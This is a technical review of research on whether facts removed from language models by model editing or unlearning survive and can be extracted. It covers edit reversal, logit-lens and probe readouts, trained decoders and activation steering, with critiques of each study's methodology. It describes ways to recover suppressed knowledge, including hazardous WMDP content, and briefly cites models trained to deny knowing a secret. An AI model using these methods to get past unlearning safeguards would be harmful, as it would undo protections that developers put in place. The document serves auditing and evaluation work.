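Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, assume that an attacker has the weights from both before and after the edit. Subtracting one set from the other gives the update, and multiplying ROME's update by $C$ gives

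$$\frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}.$$

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of the subject's key, so Sun and colleagues compared the matrix with the keys of candidate subjects to find the one that had been edited. They used a similar calculation for edits to many facts at once. They identified 93–100% of the edited subjects in batches of 10 to 100 CounterFact edits in three models, using a candidate list that included the right subjects. They then looked for the question on which the edit had most reduced the model's uncertainty.

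The researchers put their guesses at each edited question to the unedited model. With 100 MEMIT edits, their best guess for each question recovered 32–35% of the original CounterFact outputs, and their best twenty guesses recovered 74–81%. An edit can therefore reveal which fact a developer wanted to change. But these results are not evidence that the edited model kept the fact, because the answers came from the unedited model, so premise 2 of the recovery argument fails here.

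In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a mask that sets some weights of an edited matrix to zero. They trained it on 3,000 facts edited with ROME, using the original answers and the original model's outputs, and then applied it to 1,700 other ROME edits. In three models, the original answer again became more probable than the edited one for 68–82% of these facts. When they trained masks on 1,000 MEMIT edits and tested them on 1,000 others, the figure was 70–78%.

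One mask cannot contain the individual answers to 1,700 questions it was not trained on, but it could favour common answers, because the training and test facts covered the same ten relations. Full recovery would also score well below 100%. Meng and colleagues found that even unedited GPT-2 XL gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one in only about 78% of CounterFact cases. The mask's 82% for ROME edits in that model comes from a different sample, but it suggests that the mask restored the model's original tendency to favour true answers almost completely, or slightly exceeded it.

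In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a prefix of 16 vectors to go before the question, without changing the edited weights. They trained it using 1,000 edited facts and the original model's predictions, then tested it on 1,000 other facts. Across three models and five editing methods, the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's for 80% of the test facts.

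The doubt about the mask also applies to the prefix, and Baser and colleagues' results raise another. Prefixes trained on edited models also raised unedited models' accuracy on factual questions, from 36% to 55% on average. So the prefix does more than cancel an edit. It may help the model retrieve facts in general, or teach it to answer with just a name when it would otherwise have written something vaguer.

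### Where the old answer comes from

ROME's update equation makes the edited matrix return the new value for the edited key, so no method that uses only the edited model can read the old value there. In these reversals, the old answer must come from the matrix's outputs for other inputs or from other layers.

The two-by-two example shows both possibilities. Suppose the edit is much stronger and sets the value at the key to $(0, 20)$. The edited matrix then has rows $(0, 3)$ and $(20, 0)$, and its largest rank-one piece is the edit. Deleting that piece leaves

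$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rephrased key $(0.6, 0.8)$ now gives $(2.4, 0)$, which supports the old answer. The original key gives $(0, 0)$, which supports neither answer. If a real model in this state returned to its old answer at the original key, another layer would have to supply it.

In real models, $C$ is not the identity, so the edit changes the matrix only along the direction $C^{-1}k$, which generally differs from $k$. The matrix still responds as before to the part of $k$ perpendicular to that direction, so it may contribute some of the old answer once the edit is gone, though none of these studies measured how much.

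Baser and colleagues' measurements are more direct. Since the weights did not change, the prefix could act only by changing the hidden states. In MEMIT-edited models, it changed the subject's keys, which reduced the edit's contribution by 64–87%. Support for the old answer then rose in the later layers, at about the same stage as in the unedited model. We would expect this if the network could still produce the old answer once the edit became weak enough. But the contribution fell by a similar amount for facts that did not return, so weakening the edit is not enough to bring a fact back. Baser and colleagues also caution that recovering the behaviour does not show that the knowledge is intact in any particular internal representation.

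Holmov and colleagues go further and conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts rather than overwrite them. In GPT-2 XL, the signal at the layer edited by ROME was 35 times its usual size, and attention in later layers then gave the new answer much more support. The later MLPs behaved much as before. Holmov and colleagues infer that the edit draws attention away from knowledge the model still has. This is a reasonable account of the network as a whole, but ROME replaces the old value at the key in the matrix it edits, so "suppress" is the wrong word for that change.

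The lower success rates for MEMIT also fit the idea that other layers supply the answer, since MEMIT changes several of the layers that might otherwise do so. Jiang and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that an edit spread over several layers is harder to isolate. A better test would block the chosen layer's response to the subject's key in a copy of the unedited model. If the model still gave the old answer, other layers could supply it without that matrix.

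### Old outputs that were never stored facts

Most of these scores measure whether a model returns to its earlier output, which need not have been a fact. GPT-2 XL originally completed "The Evaporators was created in the country of" with "the same name, and", and it did so again after Youssef and colleagues reversed the edit. This counts as a success, although the model did not name a country either time.

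Other items contain the answer in the name. After an edit that moved the Autonomous University of Madrid to Sweden, the reversed Llama-3 placed it in "the city of Madrid". A model that had never stored the university's location could have guessed this from the name, so premise 4 fails for this item. Reversing the edit would return such a model to its original guess, and the score would count that as a recovery.

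Holmov and colleagues' figures suggest that CounterFact contains many facts that models recall only weakly. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the true answers an average probability of only about 4.5%. Some of these answers may have been stored but hard to retrieve, and others may never have been stored. The reversals are good evidence that edited models can often return to their earlier behaviour, but to show that a stored fact survived, a researcher would need to start with facts that the model had demonstrably stored and could not have guessed.

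## Reading a forgotten fact from hidden states

Researchers reverse an edit by changing the weights or the input until the model gives the old answer again. An auditor can also leave the weights unchanged, ask an ordinary question and look for the old answer in the hidden states. This requires a way to turn a vector of several thousand numbers into words.

### Candidates from the middle layers

The *logit lens* uses the model's own output matrix for this. A model normally multiplies its final hidden state by this matrix to score every possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same two steps to the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$ of an earlier layer $\ell$:

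$$D^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h^{(\ell)}),$$

where $W$ is now the output matrix, not the matrix that ROME edits. The result shows which tokens the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. If later layers override the old answer, it may still rank high in the middle of the model.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, tried this on GPT-J. They chose 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE, a set of short questions about Wikipedia facts. The model could state every chosen fact, and each answer was one token long. They edited one fact at a time with ROME or MEMIT, which rewrite the value at the subject's key. In the main experiment, the new answer was the word "dummy".

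For each fact they then drew up a list of candidates, and counted a success if the old answer was anywhere on it. They reasoned that a phone number is hardly private if it is one of ten that someone can try. They filled lists of 20 in three ways:

- the four most probable tokens at each of five layers, according to the logit lens
- the two tokens whose probability rose most from one layer to the next, at each of ten layers
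- five sampled answers to each of four rephrasings of the question, which requires no access to hidden states

After ROME edits on CounterFact, the lists from the hidden states contained the old answer for up to 38% of the facts, and the lists from rephrased questions contained it for 29%. A single candidate taken from the rising tokens was right 18% of the time. The old answer was easier to recover after MEMIT edits, when the most probable tokens included it for 67% of CounterFact facts and 89% of zsRE facts. This may be because MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers, but its edits were also weaker, which could explain the difference.

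Patil and colleagues also tried edits with other aims, including two they designed to defeat the logit lens. The table gives the share of CounterFact facts whose old answer was among the 20 candidates.

| Aim of the edit | Most probable tokens | Fastest-rising tokens | Rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 37% | 38% | 29% |
| Make the old answer improbable | 22% | 25% | 23% |
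| Give a false answer | 99% | 100% | 20% |
| Keep the old answer out of the top tokens at chosen layers | 4% | 20% | 28% |
| Spread probability evenly at chosen layers | 2% | 2% | 28% |
| None (the edit failed) | 99% | 97% | 76% |

The last row comes from a fine-tuning method that left the old answers as probable as before. It is a useful check, because it shows that the logit lens nearly always finds a fact that nobody has removed. By this measure, the usual CounterFact edit, which replaces a true answer with a false one, hid almost nothing. (On zsRE the same kind of edit hid more, and the two lens methods found 21% and 45% of the old answers.)

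Spreading the probability evenly cut the best logit lens result to 2.4%, but the model still gave 28% of the answers when the questions were rephrased. An auditor who used only the lens would have wrongly concluded that nearly all these facts were gone, because the edit had removed them from the layers the auditor examined.

In *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025) found much the same in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Methods that read its internal states recovered 30% of the deleted answers when allowed 20 candidate answers. This fell to 3.6% after an edit designed to defeat the logit lens, but varying the image and the question together still recovered 15.7%.

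### Answers that would be on the list anyway

A model that never knew a person's mother tongue will still rank English, French and Spanish high when asked for it. Some of the successes must therefore be guesses, which premise 4 of the recovery argument rules out. Patil and colleagues did not measure how many successes were guesses.

The missing number matters a great deal. Let $s$ be the share of edited facts that are still in the model, and $b$ the share of never-known facts whose answer would be on the list by luck. If surviving facts always make the list, the success rate is

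$$s + (1 - s)\,b.$$

With a success rate of 38%, $s$ is about 22% if $b$ is 20%, and about 11% if $b$ is 30%. The 18% success rate with a single candidate is better evidence, because one guess is much less likely than twenty to include the right answer by luck.

The 2% in the table is not an estimate of $b$, because that edit trained the model to treat the whole vocabulary alike at those layers, which removes ordinary guesses along with the old answer. Patil and colleagues could have taken a baseline from the 66% of CounterFact questions with one-token answers that GPT-J had failed, but they left these out. The baseline would have been rough, since Calderon and colleagues showed that models hold many facts they fail to recall.

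The rephrasing result has a different weakness, which is that its prompts may point to the answer more strongly than a question written by someone who didn't know it. Patil and colleagues had another model reword the whole statement, including the answer. They kept only the versions that ended with the answer, then cut the answer off.

The logit lens can reveal information that a model withholds. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, and to deny knowing it. They gave the lens's top tokens to a second, smaller model to guess the secret. The tokens improved its guesses, but less than the best methods that used only inputs and outputs. So the lens can miss some information even when it is certainly in the model.

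### A direction that the output matrix ignores

The logit lens reads a hidden state as the model's last layer would, so it misses any information that the output matrix does not respond to. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem that a hidden state can still contain an answer when the output reveals nothing about it.

A hidden state with two coordinates shows how this works. Suppose a model can answer only "Lima" or "Oslo", and its output matrix is

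$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a question about an author born in Lima, the hidden state is $(0, 1)$ and the two cities' scores are $(3, 3)$. For an author born in Oslo, the hidden state is $(0, -1)$ and the scores are $(-3, -3)$. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so each city gets a probability of 50% in both cases. But the second coordinate of the hidden state always distinguishes the two authors.

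Reisizadeh and colleagues call a direction $v$ *$\varepsilon$-insensitive* if a step along it changes all the scores by nearly the same amount:

$$Wv = \lambda \mathbf{1} + u, \qquad |u_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every token } i.$$

In the example, $v = (0, 1)$, $\lambda = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0$. Now let $S$ be the answer, $C$ the prompt, $R$ the hidden state and $Z$ the token that the model produces. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. The theorem gives two bounds:

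$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

Here $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ of the hidden states that go with answer $S$, $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely these positions spread, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise around them. The first bound depends on the hidden states and the second on the output matrix. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output carries no information about $S$, however much the hidden state contains.

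Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove a similar result for image classifiers. They take a network that was never trained on the forget set and add a fixed vector to its hidden state for every item in that set. If the output matrix maps this vector to zero, the outputs don't change, but a simple probe can detect the shift.

The theorem of Reisizadeh and colleagues proves less about forgetting than it seems to, because its two bounds do not measure the same thing. The bound on the output assumes that the prompt is known, and the bound on the hidden state does not. A model computes its hidden state from the prompt by a fixed calculation. Once we know the prompt, the hidden state tells us nothing more about the answer, and neither does the output, even in a model that always answers correctly. (The proof also assumes noise in the hidden state that is independent of the prompt,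 and a fixed calculation produces no such noise.)

If we do not assume that the prompt is known, even an untrained network's hidden state can "contain" an answer the network has never stored. As long as different questions produce different hidden states, someone could in principle work out the question from the state and look up the answer elsewhere. Mutual information alone therefore can't distinguish a stored fact from a missing one. The two-coordinate example still shows that a hidden state can be informative when the output is not, but only experiments can determine whether unlearning has this effect in practice.

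### Decoders trained on part of the forget set

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer of an unlearned model. Each decoder started as a copy of the model's output matrix and learned to produce the forgotten answers, word by word, from that layer's hidden states. They trained the decoders on 80% of the forget set and tested them on the other 20%.

The experiments used the TOFU, MUSE-News and WMDP benchmarks. The TOFU forget set had 400 questions and answers about 20 fictitious authors. The MUSE-News forget set had 100 passages from news articles and 100 questions about BBC stories. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge. On all three benchmarks, decoders at several layers generally scored higher than the unlearned models' normal output, though most of the layer-by-layer results appear only as curves.

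The contrast was clearest in the news passages. The original model scored 56 out of 100 for how closely its continuations matched the real articles. Three unlearning methods reduced this to 0.3 or less, but the decoders reproduced a substantial amount of the text. On WMDP, three methods scored close to zero in normal output, and the decoders again scored higher.

On the other tests, unlearning had not lowered the models' scores very much, so their answers show, without a decoder, that they still had some of the information. Unlearned models scored 39 to 53 on the news questions, compared with 64 for the original. On TOFU, the original model gave an answer that implied the right one only 27% of the time, and the unlearned models did so 16–22% of the time.

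One news question concerns the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. Models unlearned with three different methods output 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the decoders at layer 28 produced 2005 for all three. This may not be a recovered memory of the story, because a model that had never seen it could have worked out the year from the couple's widely reported civil partnership in December 2005.

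The split between training and test questions is also a problem. TOFU's forget set has 20 questions per author. If Reisizadeh and colleagues divided them at random, an average author had 16 in the training part and 4 in the test part. Suppose one training answer mentions an author's childhood in Lima. The decoder can learn to produce "Lima" whenever the hidden state indicates that author's name, and then answer a test question about the author's birthplace. Because the question contains the name, the hidden state may indicate it even if the model has lost everything else about the author. The decoder has plenty of capacity to learn these links, since an output matrix for Llama 2 7B, the model in the news experiments, has about 131 million weights.

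The decoder's success depends on the model. Reisizadeh and colleagues also developed an unlearning method, PARS, that trains a model to defeat decoders of this kind, and for that model the decoder answered the stag-party question with "2 Silicon Valley techies". But this result doesn't show whether the other models' hidden states contained the year itself or just enough about the question for a trained decoder to supply it.

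A reference model would help to separate these possibilities, but Reisizadeh and colleagues did not train decoders on one. Experiments on image classifiers by Yong and colleagues show how much a reference model can matter. They made a network forget one of ten classes, aeroplanes, and then trained a linear probe on its hidden states using labelled images from all ten. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates. The probe recognised 98% of the aeroplanes from the original network's hidden states, and 45% from those of a network that had trained without aeroplanes, where guessing would give 10%. That network had learned to detect shapes and textures from other images, and training the probe taught it which of them go with "aeroplane".

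After unlearning, the probe's accuracy ranged from 46% to 83%, depending on the method. It was 46% for a method called SCRUB, which would look like partial retention without the reference network for comparison. For four other methods it was 70% or more, well above the reference, even though the networks themselves classified almost none of the aeroplanes correctly. This is good evidence that information about the class survived those four methods.

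An auditor can also keep the forgotten facts out of the probe's training data. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) does this with sequences that follow the rules of an artificial grammar. Later training drops some of the rules. A linear probe is trained to identify the symbol behind part of a sequence using examples that follow the kept rules, then tested on examples that use the deleted ones, so it cannot have learned the deleted rules from its own training. The equivalent for TOFU would be to train a decoder on the 180 authors in the retain set and test it on the 20 forgotten ones.

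However, such a probe can fail even when the information is still there. It works only if the model represents forgotten and retained items in the same way, and unlearning may change how it represents the forgotten ones. The logit lens also requires no training on the forgotten facts, but it too can miss information that is present, because it can read only what matches the model's output matrix.

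### Why RMU passes one probe and fails another

RMU is an unlearning method that pushes the hidden states for forget-set text away from their usual values at chosen layers. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes at each layer of Zephyr-7B to pick the right option on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. The probes retrieved no meaningful information after RMU, which agrees with what the method's developers had found. However, Reisizadeh and colleagues' decoders recovered substantially more from an RMU model than its multiple-choice score would suggest.

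A linear probe on a multiple-choice question succeeds only if the model has compared the options with its stored facts and encoded the best one in a way that is consistent across questions. RMU could disrupt that comparison but leave some of the facts in the weights. A decoder that writes out the answer doesn't need the comparison, so it may find facts that the linear probe misses. But the decoder trains on related answers and has far more weights than the linear probe, so it may supply some of the facts itself.

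The linear probe's null result is therefore evidence against one easily readable form of the knowledge. The RMU model's ordinary answers are weak evidence that some knowledge remained. Only 40% of them named one of the four options, but about 40% of those were right, compared with 25% by chance. The model could also have scored above chance because it tended to name an option when the question was easier.

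A null result applies only to the prompts the auditor used. Jang and colleagues tested a second unlearning method, ELM, which reduced a model's accuracy on the same questions to about 30%. One change to the prompt, which added no relevant information, raised it to 57%, not far below the original model's 66.5%. The probes' accuracy also rose. The weights still contained the knowledge, but with the plain questions it had not reached the hidden states in a form the probes could read.

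In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) compared unlearned models with a reference model. They used linear probes on TOFU to predict whether a text belonged to the forget set. They trained one probe on the model before unlearning and another on the model afterwards, and constrained the two to make the same predictions. The information the probes could still extract under this constraint is the *residual knowledge*, which can be at most 1 bit. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, it was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.08 after RMU and 0.002 for the reference model.

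The order is plausible, but the figures are not fully consistent. Goel and colleagues divide the information in the original model into a part that unlearning removed and a part that remained. The two parts should add up to the same total for every method, since all the methods started from the same model. The totals are 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU, so at least one is wrong by 0.13 bits or more, which is larger than the entire part that remained after RMU.

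These probes also measure whether the model recognises the authors' names. A model that has learned to withhold information about certain authors has to recognise those names, so a probe could identify the forget set perfectly even if every birthplace and book title were gone from the model.

### What the probe itself contributes

A probe with enough weights can learn a task from its own training examples, even if the model doesn't encode the relevant information. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the *control task* to check for this. It gives each item a random label that stays the same each time the item appears, and trains the probe on those labels. The model cannot have stored these labels, so any success must come from the probe. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the probe's scores on the real task and the control task its *selectivity*.

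The same idea could be applied to the TOFU decoders. An experimenter could assign each forgotten author a random city, mention it in some of the training answers, and check whether the decoder produces it for the held-out questions. If the decoder produced the random cities nearly as often as the true birthplaces, the original result would be weak evidence about the model.

A weak probe can miss information that the model represents in a complicated form, and the auditor would then report a loss that never happened, so weak probes aren't always the better choice. A strong probe is more relevant when the concern is what a determined person could extract. Its strength does no harm as long as its training examples don't reveal the test answers.

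Control tasks also fail to catch some mistakes. When the test items have nothing in common with the training items, no probe can predict their random labels, so the control score will be at chance however misleading the real score is. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a linear probe to tell passages that models had memorised, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, from reworded versions. They then tested it on a passage it had not seen. With shuffled labels it scored about 50%, as expected. But when they gave it two sets of reworded passages, neither of them memorised, it could still tell them apart with up to about 70% accuracy in GPT-2 Medium and 80% in Mistral-7B. An auditor who ran only the shuffled-label check might have taken an accuracy of 80% as proof that the model had memorised the text.

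The probe did better on passages that the models really had memorised, by 19 to 35 percentage points on average across the layers of three models. Part of this advantage has nothing to do with memory, because an untrained copy of the small model Pythia-70M showed an average advantage of 19 points, more than half of the trained model's 32. The advantage appeared mainly in the first layer of the untrained copy but was strongest in the fourth layer of the trained model, so training clearly added something.

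The untrained network's score must come from the wording of the prompt, because a hidden state always carries information about the prompt. The objection that a probe's result reflects wording rather than a stored fact is the hardest to answer with a probe alone. For example, a probe can pick up the French look of the name "Lyon", and held-out questions don't solve the problem because they contain such clues too. The best protection is again to use invented facts and run the same probe on a reference model.

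Rupa and Andy also found that low probe accuracy can be misleading. After they trained models to defeat a probe, a new probe sometimes got nearly every label wrong. If a probe scores 5% on a choice between two labels, reversing its predictions would give 95%, so the information has not been erased.

Finally, a model may not use what a probe finds. In Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy removed from the hidden states of one layer the direction that their probe relied on. The probe's advantage at that layer fell from 64 points to 16, but the model's recall of the passages hardly changed. The average probability of each token fell by at most about 11%.

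If a probe can extract information without supplying it, that information is still in the system, even if the model doesn't use it. Some researchers would say that unused information is not knowledge, but for the choice between storage and access failure, this matters less than which information the probe extracts. Rupa and Andy's probe detected that the model had memorised a passage, which an auditor could learn without recovering any of its text.

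## Steering a model back to a forgotten answer

A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model never uses. In activation steering, a researcher changes the hidden states while the model runs, keeping the weights and the question the same, and checks whether the model gives the forgotten answer. Steering is therefore the closest equivalent of shining light on engram cells, and it raises the same doubt about how much of the answer the researcher has supplied.

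### How a steering vector works

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a standard way to make a steering vector. A researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of texts, say polite and rude ones, and records the hidden state at the last token of each text. The vector for layer $\ell$ is the difference between the two averages:

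$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{X \in D_+} a_\ell(X) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{X \in D_-} a_\ell(X),$$

where $D_+$ and $D_-$ are the two sets and $a_\ell(X)$ is the hidden state for text $X$. When the model later answers a question, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to its hidden state:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. In this example, the model's replies should become more polite.

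*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) tested whether a vector can also carry a fact. Jumle told two small Qwen models things such as "My dog's name is Pepper" and recorded how the sentence changed their hidden states over the next few messages. Jumle then added that change in a new conversation without the sentence, so the vector was the models' only source for the name. At one of the higher strengths, 86–89% of replies mentioned the fact without using it properly, mostly by repeating the word. At best, 15% of replies used the fact properly, compared with 96–98% when the sentence was in the prompt. The vectors also didn't help the models answer yes/no questions such as whether the dog was called Pepper. A test that only looks for the right word would count these vectors as memories, even though they carried little more than the word to say.

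*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives another reason to worry. The study kept the intervention method fixed and found that changing only the source of the activations made a substantial difference to how well steering worked. The strongest vectors came from hidden states in which the model was about to produce the desired behaviour. In a test of forgotten facts, that would be a state in which some model is about to give the answer.

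So it matters which model the vector comes from. A *self-derived* vector comes from the model that appears to have forgotten the fact, while a *donor-derived* vector comes at least partly from another model that retains it.

### Amplifying what the forgetful model computes

Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, used self-derived vectors on a version of Llama 2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. For each question, such as who Harry Potter's best male friend is, they made anonymised versions by replacing the names and places with unrelated ones. The steering vector was

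$$S_\ell(Q) = A_\ell(Q) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} A_\ell(Q_n^*),$$

where $A_\ell(Q)$ is the hidden state just before the answer to the real question $Q$, and $Q_1^*, \dots, Q_N^*$ are the anonymised versions. They added twice this vector before the last layer, and only for the first token of the answer.

Because $A_\ell(Q)$ is also the state they were steering, we can work out exactly what this does. If $\bar{A}_\ell$ is the average for the anonymised questions, the new state is

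$$A_\ell(Q) + 2S_\ell(Q) = \bar{A}_\ell + 3\left(A_\ell(Q) - \bar{A}_\ell\right).$$

Steering triples the difference between the real question and the anonymised ones. Suppose, ignoring the last layer, that the anonymised questions give "Ron" a score of 0 and "Tom" a score of 3, while the real question gives "Ron" 2 and "Tom" 3. Without steering, the unlearned model outputs "Tom". Tripling the difference raises "Ron" to 6 and leaves "Tom" at 3, so the model outputs "Ron". If the model had lost the link to Ron, both kinds of question would give "Ron" 0 and "Tom" 3, and steering would not change the output.

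Premise 2 of the recovery argument, that the intervention did not carry the information, is easy to defend here because the question names Harry but not Ron, so the link between them has to come from the model's weights. The researchers do supply a judgement about which words in the question matter, as someone might by stressing a name when asking a forgetful friend.

Seyitoğlu and colleagues tested 62 questions that the original Llama 2 answered easily, and sampled 2,000 short answers to each. They scored each answer by how often its most common word appeared among the samples. They then measured how well this score separated right answers from wrong ones using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.75 for the unlearned model without steering, 0.92 with steering, and 0.98 for the original model.

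A model can get a high AUC by consistently giving the right answer to a few questions and scattering its wrong answers on the rest, so a score of 0.92 doesn't mean that steering recovered 92% of the facts. But steering made right answers more frequent for many of the questions, and the name of Harry's best friend is hard to guess. This is fairly good evidence of an access failure, although nobody tested steering on a model that had never been trained on text about Harry Potter. The unlearned model scored 0.75 without steering, so it was already leaking some answers.

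### Where the method fails

The same method did not work on TOFU's fictitious authors. Seyitoğlu and colleagues asked 40 questions about two authors that a small model, Phi-1.5, had learned about and then unlearned. For almost every question, the model gave the right answer no more often with steering than without it, and sometimes less often.

Steering also failed on facts edited with ROME in GPT-2 XL. It made the false answer less likely but spread the probability over many tokens instead of restoring the old answer. Seyitoğlu and colleagues show two examples, the mother tongue of Go Hyeon-jeong and the citizenship of Tapio Kantanen, in which the right answer was among the top 40 tokens. They attribute this to the names, which suggest Korean and Finnish, and not to any knowledge of the two people.

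A plausible explanation is that steering works when a topic has many links. A model can get from Harry to Ron through their school, their adventures and thousands of articles, whereas it may have learned a fictitious author's birthplace from a single sentence. But the three experiments also used different models and different methods of forgetting, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

Youssef and colleagues reversed most ROME edits in the same model, so the steering failure doesn't show that the edited facts were gone. Steering probably missed something that was still there.

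The formula suggests a reason, which is that steering amplifies the edit's push towards the false answer along with anything the model still knows about the person. A ROME edit acts on the subject's name, so replacing the name also removes the edit's effect, and the difference between the real and anonymised questions then includes both. On this reasoning the false answer should have become more likely, but it became less likely and the probabilities flattened out, which looks more like disruption than recall.

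### Blurring the name with noise

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, made a similar vector without inventing new names. They added random noise to the vectors for the target's name, such as "Harry Potter", before the first layer. They subtracted the average hidden state for the noisy questions from the hidden state for the original question, and added the difference back while the model answered.

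The score measures how much of the reference answer a response contains in the right order. For Harry Potter, steering raised the score from 0.57 to 0.65, while changing the prompt reached 0.78. The original model scored 0.97. On TOFU, after gradient ascent on two authors, steering raised the score from 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.73 before unlearning.

The TOFU gain is weak evidence. It comes from 16 questions and amounts to less than one and a half extra right answers. It also depends on the layer. Steering at layer 12 gave 0.59, but steering at layer 6 gave 0.39, which is worse than no steering. When Chen and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question instead of taking the most likely one, the average was 0.418 without steering and 0.419 with it.

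Some of the other scores cannot measure recovery. On questions about real celebrities, Llama 3 scored 0.79 before unlearning, 0.87 after one unlearning method, and 0.94 after steering was added. A model can't recover more than it had, so part of the score must reflect something else. Longer answers may have raised it, because the score does not penalise extra words.

### Features borrowed from the original model

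Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a donor in *Suppression or Deletion*. They took an image classifier already trained on a very large collection of photographs and trained it further on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They then applied 12 unlearning methods to make it forget birds, and did the same with gas pumps in a second set of pictures, ImageNette.

To find what the classifier used to recognise birds, they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They picked the 20 features that best identified birds. Switching these off in the original model lowered its accuracy on birds by at least 95 percentage points and barely affected the other classes.

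For each picture of a bird, they compared the features in the original and unlearned models and changed the unlearned model's features to

$$\hat{h}[j] = h_{\text{unl}}[j] + \alpha\left(h_{\text{orig}}[j] - h_{\text{unl}}[j]\right), \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

They then let the unlearned model finish classifying the picture. If its answer was now "bird", they concluded that unlearning had only suppressed the information. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results for the best of the three layers they tried.

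| Method | Accuracy on birds after unlearning | Best accuracy with restored features |
|---|---|---|
| Training on random labels | 0% | 100% |
| SCRUB | 6% | 100% |
| SSD, which weakens selected weights | 1.3% | 48.3% |
| EU-K, which resets layers | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining without birds | 0% | 99.6% |

Eight of the 12 methods, including retraining, exceeded 80% at one or more layers on both sets of pictures. The retrained model is the most important case because it had never learned CIFAR-10's bird class. It started from the same pretrained classifier as the others and then trained on the other nine classes. Yet the restored features raised its accuracy from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer.

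Jang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining. The classifier had learned what birds look like before it was trained on CIFAR-10, and retraining on the other nine classes left those features in place. They conclude that even retraining does not achieve deletion but that resetting layers does.

The rival explanation is that the original model's features, amplified tenfold, supplied the answer to the retrained model, because the original model had already identified a bird in the same picture.

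The equation favours the second explanation, because the intervention adds a multiple of the difference between the two models. If the retrained model had kept the bird features fully intact, that difference would be zero and the intervention would do nothing at any $\alpha$. The intervention adds only what the retrained model lacks, but with $\alpha = 10$ it overshoots the original value. If a feature has a value of 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the retrained one, the new value is $0.5 + 10 \times 1.5 = 15.5$, almost eight times the original.

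Pretraining also doesn't explain why the retrained model labeled the picture "bird" rather than one of its nine other classes, since none of its remaining training pictures had that label. Perhaps its output layer came from the original model. Or perhaps the amplified features made the picture unlike the other nine classes, leaving "bird" by elimination. Amplifying random features by the same amount would have tested the second explanation.

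Both explanations may be partly right. Pretraining probably left the later layers able to respond to bird features, since the donor's signal would otherwise have had no effect, but that ability is not a memory of the CIFAR-10 birds. The 0% for EU-K is similarly ambiguous, because resetting layers may have deleted the information or left the model unable to use the donor's features. A model that never learned the class can also score high, so the other methods' high scores can't show that unlearning left the class in those models.

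### A model that never had the answer

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the equivalent test on a language model, though to study where an answer forms rather than to recover one. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on all of TOFU's authors and another on only the retain set. They then asked both copies about a forgotten author and replaced one of the second copy's hidden states, at the position where it was about to produce the next token, with the corresponding hidden state from the first.

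On its own, the second copy correctly predicted 61% of the tokens in the forgotten answers, because many of them are ordinary words and it saw the earlier part of the right answer each time. With the borrowed hidden state, it predicted 100% correctly, so one vector was enough to supply a fact that the model had never learned.

This is almost guaranteed at the last layer, where the second copy does little more than turn the borrowed state into a word. But the method also worked from earlier layers, and the layer at which it began to work varied widely between tokens. Kim and colleagues distinguish the *formation* of an answer in the earlier layers from its *readout* in the later ones. Formation requires the fact, whereas readout is a general ability that the second copy also had.

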